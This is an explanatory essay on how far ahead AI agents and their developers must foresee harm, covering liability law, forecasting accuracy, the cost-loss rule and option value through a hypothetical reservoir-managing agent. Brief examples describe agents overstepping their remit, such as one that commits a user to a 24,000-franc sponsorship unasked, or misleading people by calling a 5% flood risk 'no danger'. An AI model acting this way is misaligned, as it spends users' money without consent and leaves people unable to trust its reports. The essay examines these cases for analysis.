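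The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, sets longer time limits for claims. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. They have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear.

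Suppose a company supplies the reservoir agent in January 2027. If a defect in the agent floods a house in 2039, the ten-year limit for claims will have passed, so the owner can't claim from the company even if its engineers could easily have foreseen the flood. But someone whose illness takes twenty years to appear can still claim. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, so a company that keeps rebuilding its agent could remain liable for much longer. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help farmers who lost only income.

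The directive comes closest to a limit on foresight in a defence that lets manufacturers escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Member states may remove this defence for some products. In a 1997 case about the same defence in the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is based on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what was normal in its industry.

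The new directive also extends the relevant period. The manufacturer must show that the defect was undiscoverable when the product went on the market and for as long as the manufacturer controlled the product. A company that regularly updates an AI agent may keep control of it for years, and can't rely during that time on what scientists knew at launch. The defence concerns defects in the product, though, and doesn't set a date after which the company may stop considering the product's effects on a valley.

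### Forecasters on trial

Courts have also judged forecasters. On 31 March 2009, six Italian scientists and a civil protection official met in L'Aquila to assess a long series of small earthquakes. They considered a large earthquake unlikely but didn't rule it out. Shortly before the meeting, the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, and had agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists don't accept his reasoning about the tremors. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some victims would normally have gone outdoors after a tremor but stayed inside because officials had reassured them.

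In October 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. The judge agreed, but had convicted the men for assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

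The final result is easier to defend than the first verdict because it punished a confident public statement that had no scientific basis, not an uncertain judgment that turned out badly. A similar distinction would make sense for the reservoir agent. If it estimates a 5% chance of flooding but tells residents there is no danger, it has misled them even if the town stays dry.

The first verdict also shows how prosecution can distort forecasts. The head of the government's expert commission on major risks resigned after the verdict, saying its members couldn't work calmly under such conditions. Those who stay in such jobs have a reason to exaggerate risks, because a court is more likely to punish a missed warning than a false alarm. If the developers of the agent in the earlier example also feared punishment, they could have it warn the town before all 100 releases. It would never miss a flood,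 but 90 warnings would be false and residents would soon ignore them.

### Who should answer for an unpredictable agent?

Legal scholars disagree about how these rules should apply when an AI agent does something its makers didn't expect. California has settled part of the question with AB 316, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence, according to *Acting with AI*. A developer could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

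Abungu wants to make that argument harder to win. Suppose a hospital's AI scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for an operation, and the patient dies. In states such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts when deciding whether a duty exists, the developer might win before the case reached a jury by showing that nobody could have anticipated this particular scheduling error. Under Abungu's proposal, a judge would ask only whether the case involved a personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent. If it did, the developer owed a duty, and a jury would decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote.

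The justification is that developers chose to build unpredictable systems. They could have built simpler systems that people can inspect, but they preferred the performance of large neural networks. They also let those networks find their own ways to reach a goal. Abungu concludes that developers shouldn't be able to use the resulting opacity as a defence.

One objection to Abungu's argument is that complex systems are naturally opaque. Abungu replies that developers could reduce opacity if they made that a priority. Another is that every leading company uses the same methods, to which Abungu replies that courts have often found a whole industry's customs careless. A harder objection comes from Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who argue that liability for unforeseeable harm can't make anyone more careful, because nobody can guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu replies that such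 liability could still encourage general precautions, such as more transparent designs, and that compensating victims matters too.

These replies are only partly convincing. A developer often can't replace a language-model agent with a transparent system that does the same job, so in many cases the choice is whether to build the agent at all. The argument also covers only one source of unpredictability, the agent's own behavior. A perfectly transparent agent still couldn't predict whether a valley's farmers will give up after two dry years. That kind of uncertainty, which no developer chose, is usually the larger problem for slow effects on society.

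Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people predict one another fairly well because they share bodies, experiences and culture. They apply the same instincts to AI systems that sound human, but these instincts fail. One of Rane's examples is a self-driving Uber that hit a pedestrian because it didn't recognise jaywalking. Developers can discover such faults by testing, but they have little incentive to look because they may have to fix or disclose any they find.

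Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI for decisions that could seriously harm people. Developers could rebut these presumptions with evidence such as published studies of how a system behaves, independent tests on a representative sample of its real uses, and a new review whenever someone adapts it to a different purpose. Courts would also ask whether the developer had suppressed any unpleasant results.

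This puts the burden on the party that can most easily find out. But Rane overstates the secrecy by claiming that the makers of the main closed systems publish none of their testing. OpenAI and Anthropic release long reports on safety tests with their major models, although outsiders often can't check them. The presumption against high-stakes uses also doesn't account for the risk of relying on a human operator, who can flood the town too. If the agent forecasts better, keeping it out could lead to more deaths.

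### The agent's own forecasts as evidence

*Operational Agency* treats an agent's predictions as evidence of foreseeability and distinguishes two kinds of foresight. The first is knowledge in the training data, since a developer who trains a model on documents that describe a risk can't easily claim to have been unaware of it. The second is the agent's own risk estimates, such as a logged warning that a plan may cause harm.

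An agent's logs are better evidence of what it could have foreseen than its training data. A large language model has read about almost every hazard that anyone has described, so if training data were enough, almost every harm would count as foreseeable. Having read about a risk also doesn't mean a model can predict it. In Tetlock's research, border specialists knew far more than the generalists but forecast no better.

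If the agent lists a thousand possible consequences before each release, a claimant will nearly always find a logged warning that came true. A court should therefore look at the probability the agent gave, and correct it for any miscalibration the developer knew about from the agent's record. A warning about an effect eighteen years away should count for much less, because the agent has no such record for predictions that far ahead.

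Using logs in court also gives developers a reason to record less. To counter this, the "Reasonable Agent" standard in *Acting with AI* would require tamper-evident records of an agent's instructions, actions and approvals. If these were missing or selective, courts could treat that as evidence against whoever controlled the records. Besides the confirmations and uncertainty displays described earlier, the standard would have agents check periodically that they are still doing what the user wants.

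In one of its cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A confirmation step would have prevented this without anyone having to foresee that particular mistake.

This is a strength of the standard, because a court can check whether a safeguard exists more easily than it can decide what was foreseeable. But *Acting with AI* acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the safeguards work, and that users may get used to approving every request. The safeguards also suit sudden harms better than gradual ones. In the first section's example, the routine daily releases that emptied the reservoir might never have triggered a request for confirmation.

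### Whose skill sets the bar?

Each of these proposals needs a rule for whose foresight counts. A court could judge the authority by what its own agent predicted, what a reasonable person would have predicted, or what the best available forecaster would have predicted.

Judging people only by their own forecasts rewards them for not investigating risks. In the first section's example, 10 of the 100 releases flooded the town. Suppose that clearing the low-lying streets before a release costs the authority $200,000 and prevents a $1 million loss if the town floods. An authority with no forecasts knows only the 10% base rate, so it calculates an expected loss of $100,000 per release. This is less than the cost of clearing the streets, so the Hand formula never requires the authority to clear them.

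Suppose the authority uses the agent that estimates a 40% chance of flooding for 20 of the releases and 2.5% for the rest. The expected loss for each of those 20 is $400,000, so the authority must clear the streets under the formula. The streets are then clear for 8 of the 10 floods.

| Per 100 releases | No forecasts | With the agent's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Times the authority must clear the streets | 0 | 20 |
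| Cost to the authority | $0 | $4 million |
| Flood losses in the town | $10 million | $2 million |
| Total | $10 million | $6 million |

The forecasts save $4 million overall, but they cost the authority an extra $4 million. If the law judged the authority only by what it knew, the authority could save that money by switching the agent off. A developer deciding whether to test for a fault has the same incentive to avoid finding out.

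*Operational Agency* cites American rules that hold manufacturers to an expert's knowledge and treat sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. It also discusses *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case in which tugboats lacked radio receivers that would have let their crews hear weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Judge Hand, who later wrote the barge opinion, held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. *Operational Agency* argues that a developer who ignores its own system's warnings is in a weaker position than the tug owners, because the developer already has the information.

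The reasonable person standard is a poor test of foreseeability when better forecasts are available. Most people can't interpret a set of 50 rainfall forecasts, but an authority that has bought a system to do it shouldn't be able to argue that an ordinary person couldn't have either. American law already takes account of a defendant's above-average skill.

Holding everyone to the standard of the best forecaster, however, is too strict. The best forecaster for heat may be poor at wind, and may be too expensive for a small town. Hindsight can also distort the choice of forecaster. If 200 forecasters each issued warnings on a random 5% of days, about ten would have warned of any given disaster, and a claimant could call one of them as an expert. A court should therefore choose its benchmark by the forecasters' records before the event. For many questions about the next few months, the benchmark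 could well be an AI system, since the best ones now roughly match superforecasters.

A better rule would apply the Hand formula to the search for information. In this example, the forecasts are worth $4 million per 100 releases, or $40,000 per release. If the authority could buy them for $5,000 a release, failing to do so would be careless, and a court should judge it as if it had them. If they cost $60,000 a release, it could reasonably do without. The authority would then answer for what it knew and what it could have learned at a reasonable price. This works well for floods three days ahead, but for settlement in twenty years, nobody has the records needed to tell which forecasts are worth buying.

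### What developers ask of their models

AI developers' own rules apply before any court gets involved. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider how responsible it would be for a harm, including whether it would be a distant cause or a direct contributor. Anthropic also holds direct harms to a stricter standard than harms that happen through someone else's free choice.

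This is distance in a chain of causes, which differs from distance in time. If the reservoir agent opens a gate and the water reaches the town three days later, the agent directly causes a delayed harm. If it persuades a farmer to open his own gate and the field below floods within a minute, the harm is immediate but the agent is a more distant cause. Causal distance often grows with time, as Andrews noted, but a model that measured causal distance by time would discount slow poisoning because the victim falls ill years later.

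The constitution's standard depends partly on what the model itself knows. Its absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons, apply when Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing the forbidden thing. The constitution leaves less certain cases to Claude's judgment. It counters the weakness of any standard tied to what an agent happens to know by asking Claude to avoid motivated reasoning and to keep a calibrated sense of its situation and the stakes. It doesn't specify how much effort Claude should put into investigating a harm that might be years away.

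OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Its reference to "foreseeable consequences" raises the same questions as the legal term, but there is no century of case law to help answer them. The September 2025 version required the agreed scope of a model's autonomous work to include a time or condition at which the model would stop unless the user renewed permission. This rule limits how long an agent acts and doesn't set how far ahead it must predict, but an agent that has to stop after a week has less opportunity to build up a slow harm, even if it can't foresee one.

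Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, relies less on foresight. It ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model can follow those rules without predicting anything. But people have to notice a harm before they can step in, and the valley could be losing its farms for years before anyone connected the loss with how the agent runs the river.

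## How likely must a harm be before an agent takes precautions?

An agent that forecasts a 30% chance of flooding still has to decide whether to take precautions. Meteorologists make such decisions with a rule that uses the same comparison as the Hand formula but solves it for the probability at which precautions become worthwhile. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the rule to the early twentieth century.

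Suppose a precaution costs $C$, and that without it the harm would cause a loss of $L$. Now take all the occasions on which the chance of harm is $p$. Acting costs $C$ every time. Not acting costs nothing on most of those occasions and $L$ on a fraction $p$ of them, so it costs $pL$ on average. Acting is cheaper when $C < pL$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. In the earlier example, clearing the low-lying streets cost $200,000 and prevented a $1 million loss, so the ratio is 0.2 and the authority should clear them whenever the chance of a flood is above 20%. A shopkeeper who can spend $100 to move $5,000 of stock upstairs should do so whenever the chance is above 2%. If the forecast is 10%, the shopkeeper should act and the authority shouldn't. A plain "flood" or "no flood" forecast can't guide both decisions, which is the main practical argument for having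 agents report probabilities.

### Precautions that only partly work

The simple rule assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share $e$, acting costs $C + p(1-e)L$ on average, and the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

If clearing the streets saves only half the loss, because water still gets into the houses, the threshold rises from 20% to 40%.

The authority may not know $e$. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, studied American electricity companies that send repair crews to an area before a storm. The crews can shorten power cuts but can't prevent them. The outage records don't show how much shorter the crews make them, so the researchers had to assume a range, and the estimated benefit varied fivefold across it.

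Some precautions also cost more when the harm doesn't come. Suppose the agent lowers the reservoir before a storm. If the storm arrives, the reservoir refills and the town suffers $100,000 of damage instead of $1 million. If it doesn't, the authority loses $300,000 of water. If $p$ is the chance of the storm, lowering the reservoir costs, in millions, $0.1p + 0.3(1-p)$ on average, and leaving it alone costs $p$. The two are equal at $p = 0.25$, so the agent should lower the reservoir when the chance of the storm is above 25%.

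### What happens as the forecast fades

None of these thresholds depends on lead time. The forecast does. As a signal becomes less informative, a calibrated forecast moves towards the base rate, because that is what it takes for the stated probabilities to keep matching the observed frequencies. If the base rate is $b$, the signal would justify a forecast of $s$ at full strength, and it keeps a share $w$ of its weight, then

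$$p = b + w(s - b)$$

Suppose the river floods the town's market square on 5% of wet-season days. One day ahead, upstream gauge readings justify a forecast of 80%, which is 75 percentage points above that base rate. Suppose an equally alarming signal raises the forecast by half as much at seven days and by a twentieth as much at thirty. The forecasts are then 5 + 0.5 × 75 = 42.5% and 5 + 0.05 × 75 = 8.75%.

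The authority can book three precautions at any of these lead times. The cost-loss ratio is 0.5 for temporary housing for the residents, 0.1 for hired pumps, and 0.02 for a rescue boat on standby.

| Days ahead | Forecast | Housing (act above 50%) | Pumps (act above 10%) | Boat (act above 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 42.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 8.75% | No | No | Yes |
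| No skill at all | 5% | No | No | Yes |

Fading skill rules out the expensive precaution first, then the moderate one. It never rules out the boat.

Reassuring signals also become less informative further ahead. If the gauges justify a forecast of 0% one day ahead, the authority can send the boat home. An equally reassuring signal seven days ahead lowers the forecast only to 2.5%, which is still above the 2% threshold, so the boat stays. As forecasts lose skill, an agent therefore takes expensive precautions less often, but takes very cheap ones more often because it can no longer tell which days are safe.

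### Precautions that need no forecast

Palmer and Richardson (2014) show in *Decisions, decisions…!* that someone who knows only the base rate of a harm should always take a precaution whose cost-loss ratio is below that rate, and never take one whose ratio is above it.

If the square floods on 5% of days and a flood would cost $1 million without the boat, the expected loss is $50,000 a day. The boat costs $20,000 a day, so using it every day saves $30,000 a day on average, even if the agent cannot predict which days will flood. Drivers likewise wear seat belts on every trip without forecasting a crash.

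A harm-avoidance standard should not scale an agent's duty in proportion to its forecasting skill, because the duty would shrink too quickly as harms become more distant in time. Skill falls even faster than the forecasts in the table suggest. If every forecast keeps a share $w$ of its distance from the base rate, the Brier skill score falls to $w^2$ of its former level. The score is a quarter of its one-day value at seven days and 1/400 at thirty. A duty scaled to skill would practically disappear at thirty days, and the authority would cancel a boat that saves $30,000 a day.

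Still, an agent can think of thousands of precautions that seem easy, and it can't have a duty to take them all for that reason alone. It has to count the time it spends investigating and the attention of the people it interrupts. The rule also needs a base rate that someone has measured and that still holds. The authority has one for floods in the square but not for farmers leaving the valley, so it can't simply rely on a base rate for that harm.

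### What a forecast is worth

The cost-loss rule also gives a way to measure how much a forecast helps. The economic value score is the share of a perfect forecast's savings that a real forecast achieves:

$$V = \frac{E_{base} - E_{forecast}}{E_{base} - E_{perfect}}$$

Each $E$ is the average expense, counting both precautions and losses. $E_{base}$ is the expense of always acting or never acting, whichever is lower, and $E_{perfect}$ is the expense of acting only when the harm is coming. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the user would do as well with the base rate.

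The first section's agent forecast a 40% chance of flooding for 20 releases, of which 8 flooded the town, and 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 did. Here is what those forecasts are worth at different costs of clearing the streets, with a $1 million loss for each flood that catches the town unprepared:

| Cost of clearing | Cost-loss ratio | Base rate only | Agent's forecasts | Perfect forecasts | Value |
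|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.02 | $2 million | $2 million | $0.2 million | 0 |
| $100,000 | 0.1 | $10 million | $4 million | $1 million | 0.67 |
| $200,000 | 0.2 | $10 million | $6 million | $2 million | 0.50 |
| $500,000 | 0.5 | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million | 0 |

The forecasts are identical in every row. They are worth nothing at $20,000, because the authority should clear the streets every time, and nothing at $500,000, because even a 40% chance of harm isn't enough to justify clearing them. They are worth most when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, here 0.1. Richardson shows that this holds for yes-or-no forecasts in general. At that ratio, a user who knows only the base rate has no reason to prefer acting or not acting, so any extra information helps.

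The Brier skill score for these forecasts was 0.25. If users' cost-loss ratios were spread evenly from 0 to 1, this score would equal the share of the possible savings that they achieved between them. But real ratios seem to be mostly low. The few studies that Richardson found put them at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01–0.12 for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. So a forecast with a poor skill score can still be useful. ECMWF's five-day forecasts of heavy rain in the winter of 2001–02 had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, yet users whose ratio was near the 2% base rate could get about 60% of the savings that a perfect forecast would give.

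More recent studies report values by lead time. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) turned an AI model that makes single forecasts into an ensemble and compared the ensemble with the original model at weather stations. Golkar and colleagues used AI weather forecasts to predict power cuts in American counties. The table gives the peak value, which is the value to the users best placed to benefit.

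| What was forecast | At 1 day | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually hot or cold weather, ensemble | 0.68–0.71 | 0.26–0.27 at 10 days | Almeida and colleagues |
| The same, single forecast | 0.47 | 0.04–0.05 at 10 days | Almeida and colleagues |
| Unusually strong wind, ensemble | 0.34 | None from 7 days | Almeida and colleagues |
| Power cuts | 0.38 | 0.30 at 5 days | Golkar and colleagues |

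Ten days ahead, the ensemble's temperature forecasts still give the users who benefit most about a quarter of the possible savings, while the single forecast gives almost none. Forecasts of strong wind become worthless within a week, so even within one weather model, how far ahead a forecast is useful depends on what is being forecast.

AI's advantage over older systems can also grow with lead time. Price and colleagues found that, for a cyclone precaution with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, GenCast's value was 11% higher than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble one day ahead, 38% higher three days ahead and 106% higher five days ahead.

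*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that the models it tested struggled to provide value for rain and wind at cost-loss ratios below about 0.01. Ensemble size is probably part of the reason. With 50 members, the smallest chance above zero that an ensemble can show is 2%, which is too coarse for someone who should act at 0.5%. Richardson calculates that for an event with a 1% base rate, several hundred members could benefit users with low ratios, who have the most to lose relative to the cost of protecting themselves.

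Better forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. When Golkar and colleagues gave their model information about soil, snow and tree cover, its skill at forecasting one day ahead rose by 17.5%, but they detected no improvement in where it would have sent crews. Crews go only to the top-ranked tenth of counties, so a better ranking further down doesn't change where they go. The researchers also had only 72 six-hour periods of heavy outages on which to test crew placement, so they could have missed a modest improvement. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) argues that researchers should score the decisions that forecasts lead to, and the water authority would be wise to do the same with its agent.

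### When the agent is too sure

The rule works only if the agent's forecasts are calibrated, meaning that harm occurs in about 20% of the cases given a 20% chance. The overconfident agent in the first section sorted the releases into the same two groups as the other agent but forecast 90% and 0% instead of 40% and 2.5%. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, its overconfidence does no damage, since both agents clear the streets for the same 20 releases.

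The authority would be better off ignoring the overconfident agent when clearing the streets costs very little or a great deal. If clearing them costs $20,000, the agent doesn't clear them for the 80 releases it considers safe, and two floods catch the town unprepared. The total is $2.4 million, compared with $2 million for clearing the streets every time. If clearing them costs $500,000, the agent does it 20 times and the total is $12 million, compared with $10 million for never clearing them. The agent's value scores in the two cases are about −0.22 and −0.4, respectively.

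The authority could use a reliability diagram to correct these forecasts, and it can correct long-range ones in the same way. Suppose the agent forecasts an 80% chance of flooding a month ahead, and the square floods on 8.75% of those occasions. The agent has failed to move its forecast towards the base rate of 5%, and the authority can calculate how much weight to give the signal: (8.75 − 5)/(80 − 5), or one twentieth.

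Forecasters often predict a quantity, such as the number of homes without power, by giving a range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Conformal prediction compares past ranges with what happened, calculates how much wider they needed to be to reach 90%, and widens new ranges by that amount. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies this method to the AI weather models GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM.

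The method assumes that the future resembles the period used for the check, and it can fail when the two differ. Golkar and colleagues calibrated their ranges on outage records from 2023, when tropical cyclones caused 448 of the outages, and tested them on records from 2024, when tropical cyclones caused 1,783. The 90% ranges contained 86% of outcomes overall but only 48% of those caused by tropical cyclones. A company that checked only the overall figure would have been far too confident in its ranges during the storms that did the most damage.

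Calibrating separately for each type of hazard raised the cyclone figure to 79% and made the ranges only 11% wider on average. But the researchers took the type of hazard from reports written after each storm, so nobody could use this version before a storm. They also enlarged the sample by adding the year they had trained the model on. That made the ranges worse, because a model's errors are unusually small on data it has already learned from. An authority checking its agent should therefore use only cases the agent hasn't seen, and look separately at the harms it most fears.

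### One choice made ten million times

So far the agent has been making one decision at a time. But a developer may sell the same agent to thousands of customers, and copies of it will face similar choices millions of times. Suppose one routine action has a 1-in-100,000 chance of seriously injuring somebody. In a single case, most people would ignore the risk. Over ten million uses, the expected number of injuries is

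$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 100$$

If the cases are independent, the actual number will very probably be between 80 and 120. Nobody can name the victims beforehand, but the developer can foresee roughly how many there will be.

When a precaution has a cost every time it is used, repetition doesn't change how likely a harm must be to justify it. Suppose an injury causes a $1 million loss, and a confirmation step prevents 100 injuries over ten million uses, or $100 million of harm. If the step takes $5 of each user's time, it costs $50 million in total and is worth having. If it takes $20, it costs $200 million and isn't worth having. The conclusions are the same for a single use, because the step prevents an average of $10 of harm per use.

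Repetition does change the case for precautions that the developer pays for only once. Spending $2 million to fix the fault would be absurd for a single use with an expected loss of $10, but it is clearly worthwhile for ten million uses, where the expected loss totals $100 million. An agent that considers each use separately will never find a reason to ask for the fix, so the duty has to fall on whoever can see all the uses together, usually the developer.

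Anthropic asks Claude to take something like this wider view. Its constitution gives the example of a message asking which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, and suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending it. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, the information is easy to find, and knowing it helps people avoid accidents, so Claude can probably answer. Claude should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Because so many people send similar messages, Claude's responses are "more like policies than individual choices".

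The constitution adds that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking mean harm, because they could do little damage or the remaining users would benefit a great deal. This is the cost-loss rule with refusal as the precaution, which denies help to every honest user. Refusing at one in a million makes sense only if the harm is at least a million times as bad as turning one person away. That is plausible for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, but for few other requests.

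Copies of one model share their faults, though, so their failures aren't independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has a hidden flaw that injures one user in 1,000, and a 99% chance that it is harmless. The average risk is still 1 in 100,000 and the expected number of injuries is still 100. But there is now a 99% chance of no injuries and a 1% chance of about 10,000. After the first hundred uses without an injury, the developer would have learned almost nothing about whether the agent has the flaw.

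### Disasters with unknown odds

The cost-loss rule minimizes average expense, but some reasonable people care about more than the average. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán compare two bets on a coin toss in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024). One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but someone who couldn't survive losing a million has good reason to refuse the second. Richardson allows for this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the user. A user who dreads a large loss will then take precautions at a lower probability than $C/L$. This fixes the rule for people who can say how much they dread the loss.

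A harder problem is that the probability of a disaster may be almost unknown. Suppose a dam failure would cost $10 billion and a special inspection costs $100,000. The inspection is then worth its cost if the probability of failure is above a threshold of 1 in 100,000. If the agent has made 1,000 releases without a failure, the true risk per release could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. No record the authority could collect would show whether the risk is above or below that threshold.

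The agent can at least handle its uncertainty correctly by averaging the possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, as the rule requires. Say its engineers think the risk over the coming season is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The average is about 1 in 20,000, so the expected loss is $500,000 and the inspection is easily worth it. Nearly all of that expected loss comes from the possibility that the higher estimate is right. A common mistake is to use a figure midway between the two in orders of magnitude, about 1 in 300,000. That figure is below the threshold, so the agent would skip the inspection.

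Clatterbuck and colleagues describe people who go further and dislike a bet more when they don't know its odds. Others ignore very small probabilities altogether. That approach is attractive for an AI agent because the agent can always invent a far-fetched catastrophe large enough to justify any precaution. But an agent that ignored every risk below 1 in 10,000 would also allow all ten million uses in the earlier example, which would cause about 100 injuries. If a standard has a cut-off, it should apply to the total risk from a policy, not to each use. When there is no evidence for an imagined catastrophe, the agent should also check whether the precaution could just as plausibly cause serious harm. For example, emptying the reservoir in case the dam fails could cause a drought.

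### When one person pays and another is harmed

Farmers who water their sheds before a hot day pay for the precaution and benefit from it. In most of the reservoir agent's decisions, the cost and the benefit go to different people. Suppose the agent can protect the town from an expected loss of $150,000 by releasing water that is worth $100,000 to ten farmers. The rule allows the release because it reduces the total expected loss by $50,000. If the same situation recurs, the rule allows the release each time, and the same ten farmers bear the loss. The authority could compensate them and still come out ahead, but the rule doesn't require it to.

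Adding up losses in money also favours richer people. A $20,000 flood barrier is worth putting up at a 2% risk if it protects a street of houses that would suffer $1 million of damage. If the next street has just as many families but cheaper houses that would suffer only $200,000 of damage, the same barrier isn't worth putting up until the risk reaches 10%. Palmer and Richardson point out that the loss can include human suffering, provided that somebody can put a number on it. The authority should set that number publicly rather than leave the agent to infer it from property prices.

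Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for deciding an agent's attitude to risk. The agent can be a proxy that copies its user's attitude, or a tool whose attitude the developer sets or limits. Copying the user seems right when the user bears the consequences, as with a gamble on getting a table at a popular restaurant. It seems wrong for managing a reservoir, because a manager who enjoys taking chances would be risking other people's homes.

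An agent should rule out some harms entirely instead of weighing them against benefits. If a calculation favours saving the town by flooding a farmhouse with a family inside, the agent still shouldn't do it. Anthropic treats its absolute prohibitions this way. They limit what Claude may do regardless of how the harms and benefits compare, and the company accepts that this will occasionally give the wrong answer in exchange for reliable behaviour.

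An agent that respects rights still needs a threshold. Every release has a tiny chance of drowning someone, so an agent that treated any risk of death as a violation could never open a gate, and keeping the gates shut can drown people too. A workable compromise would forbid the agent to sacrifice anyone knowingly, limit the risk it may impose on any one person, and let it use the cost-loss rule within that limit. The limit would have to cover the total risk over a period, because the risks from single releases add up. If the authority allowed a 1-in-a-million risk of death per release, someone living by the river would face a risk of about 1 in 2,700 over a year of daily releases.

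## Which precautions suit near and distant harms?

A week before a possible flood, the reservoir agent can hire pumps, do without them, or wait for a better forecast. The cost-loss rule compares acting with not acting at a single moment, so it doesn't cover waiting.

Take pumps that cost $100,000 today and would prevent a $1 million loss. The seven-day forecast gives a 42.5% chance of flooding, far above the 10% threshold, so the rule favours hiring them. But suppose that by the day before, new gauge readings will have moved the forecast to either 80% or 5%, with equal chances. If it rises to 80%, the agent can still hire the pumps at a last-minute price. If it falls to 5%, the agent does without them and accepts an expected loss of $50,000. With a last-minute price of $120,000, the average cost of waiting, in dollars, is

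$$0.5 \times 120{,}000 + 0.5 \times 50{,}000 = 85{,}000$$

so the agent should wait. With a last-minute price of $200,000, waiting costs $125,000 on average, and the agent should hire the pumps today.

The agent might also pay a deposit to reserve the pumps at today's price while it waits for a better forecast. If the deposit is $10,000, the average cost is 10,000 + 0.5 × 100,000 + 0.5 × 50,000 = $85,000, however high the last-minute price goes.

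### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting matters more when nobody can undo the act. Arrow and Fisher studied this problem for the development of natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Many economists call the value of waiting in such cases "option value". The OECD calls it "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

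Suppose an AI agent proposes to close the canal that supplies a farming valley and sell the water to a suburb. Once the canal closes, it collapses and the farmers leave for good. Closing it now brings a net gain of $0.5 million over the next ten years, counting everyone's gains and losses. After that, it brings a further net gain of $10 million if the suburb grows, or a net loss of $8 million if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and in ten years everyone will know which has happened.

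| Decision | Average result |
|---|---|
| Never close the canal | 0 |
| Close it now | 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = $1.5 million |
| Keep it open and decide in ten years | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = $5 million |

Waiting is better by $3.5 million, because the authority gives up a small early gain but avoids the $8 million loss. An analyst who compared only the first two rows would close the canal.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general version. If $X$ is the later gain from the irreversible act and $E$ means the average over what might happen, then for a choice like this one

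$$\text{option value} = E[\max(X, 0)] - \max(E[X], 0)$$

The first term is the average result for someone who learns $X$ before choosing, and the second is the result for someone who has to choose using only the average. For the canal, the option value is 5 − 1 = $4 million. Fisher proves that option value is never negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the news and do what they would have done anyway. This holds even for someone who doesn't dislike risk.

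The canal also shows why irreversible acts need more care when foresight is poor. Suppose the agent could forecast the suburb's growth well enough to narrow the outcomes to a gain of $2.5 million or a loss of $0.5 million. The average is still $1 million, but the value of waiting falls to $1.25 million, which is less than the $1.5 million from closing the canal at once. The agent should therefore close it at once, though it should wait when the range is wider.

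Option value depends on learning something in the meantime, though, so it is zero if nobody will know any more about the suburb in ten years. Delay can also do irreversible harm. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026) describes Somali herders who knew in 2021 that forecasters expected drought but hesitated to sell animals, because a sale would lock in a loss if the rains improved. But waiting can also leave herders with dead animals, an equally irreversible loss.

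### Matching the action to the notice

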